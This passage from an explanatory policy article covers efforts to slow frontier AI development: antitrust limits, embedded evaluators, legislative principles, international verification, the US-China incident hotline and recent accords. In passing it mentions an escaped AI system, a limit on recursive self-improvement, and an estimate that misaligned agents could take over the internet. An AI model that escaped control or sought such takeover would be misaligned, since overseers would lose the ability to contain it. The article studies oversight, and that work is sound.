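Companies that agreed to slow down together could violate American competition law, which forbids rivals to make agreements that restrain trade. A promise not to train a better model looks much like a promise to limit production. Shared safety tests are easier to defend, because companies in many industries agree on technical standards. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could exempt such agreements or, more simply, impose the limit itself, so that companies would only be obeying the law.

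This obstacle exists for a good reason. If the three or four largest companies could agree in private on how fast to improve their products, they could also use safety as an excuse to charge more and keep newcomers out. A public limit with an outside referee would carry less of this risk. Pachocki did not say who the referee should be.

Each side also needs to know that the other is complying. Within a company, embedded evaluators can see training runs, incident reports and the work staff are doing, none of which appears in a test of the finished model. Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any promise about pace. But a company that lets them in voluntarily can presumably also ask them to leave. One of Amodei's five principles for legislation would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The other four are risk assessments, mandatory testing, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement,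 and a power to block training or release when safeguards have not kept up with capabilities.

Nobody has an equivalent for states. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei's June essay, argues that a risk to the whole world needs an authority wider than one group of allies. It proposes a UN General Assembly process to work out how to verify limits on frontier AI, drawing on decades of arms control. It also proposes a body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. Inspectors have checked nuclear sites under arms control treaties even in periods of great distrust. But AI methods are easier to hide than uranium, and the two countries with the most to inspect would have to let the inspectors in. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while seeking its cooperation. That may give the United States something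 to bargain with, but it also gives Beijing a reason to suspect that the slowdown is meant for China alone.

### How governments responded

The American government's main response was the voluntary accord, and no federal law limiting the pace of AI had passed by early December. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking an escaped system for a deliberate attack. It does not require either country to slow down, but exchanging accident reports will give both governments at least some shared evidence if they ever discuss limits.

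On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China and Meta did not sign. Neither did Google, although its leaders had agreed in September that the industry should slow down. Its absence from such a mild agreement makes a stricter one look less likely.

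Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Even if they meet his deadline, the framework will arrive in November 2027, two months after the end of the period in which Amodei estimated that a group of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet.
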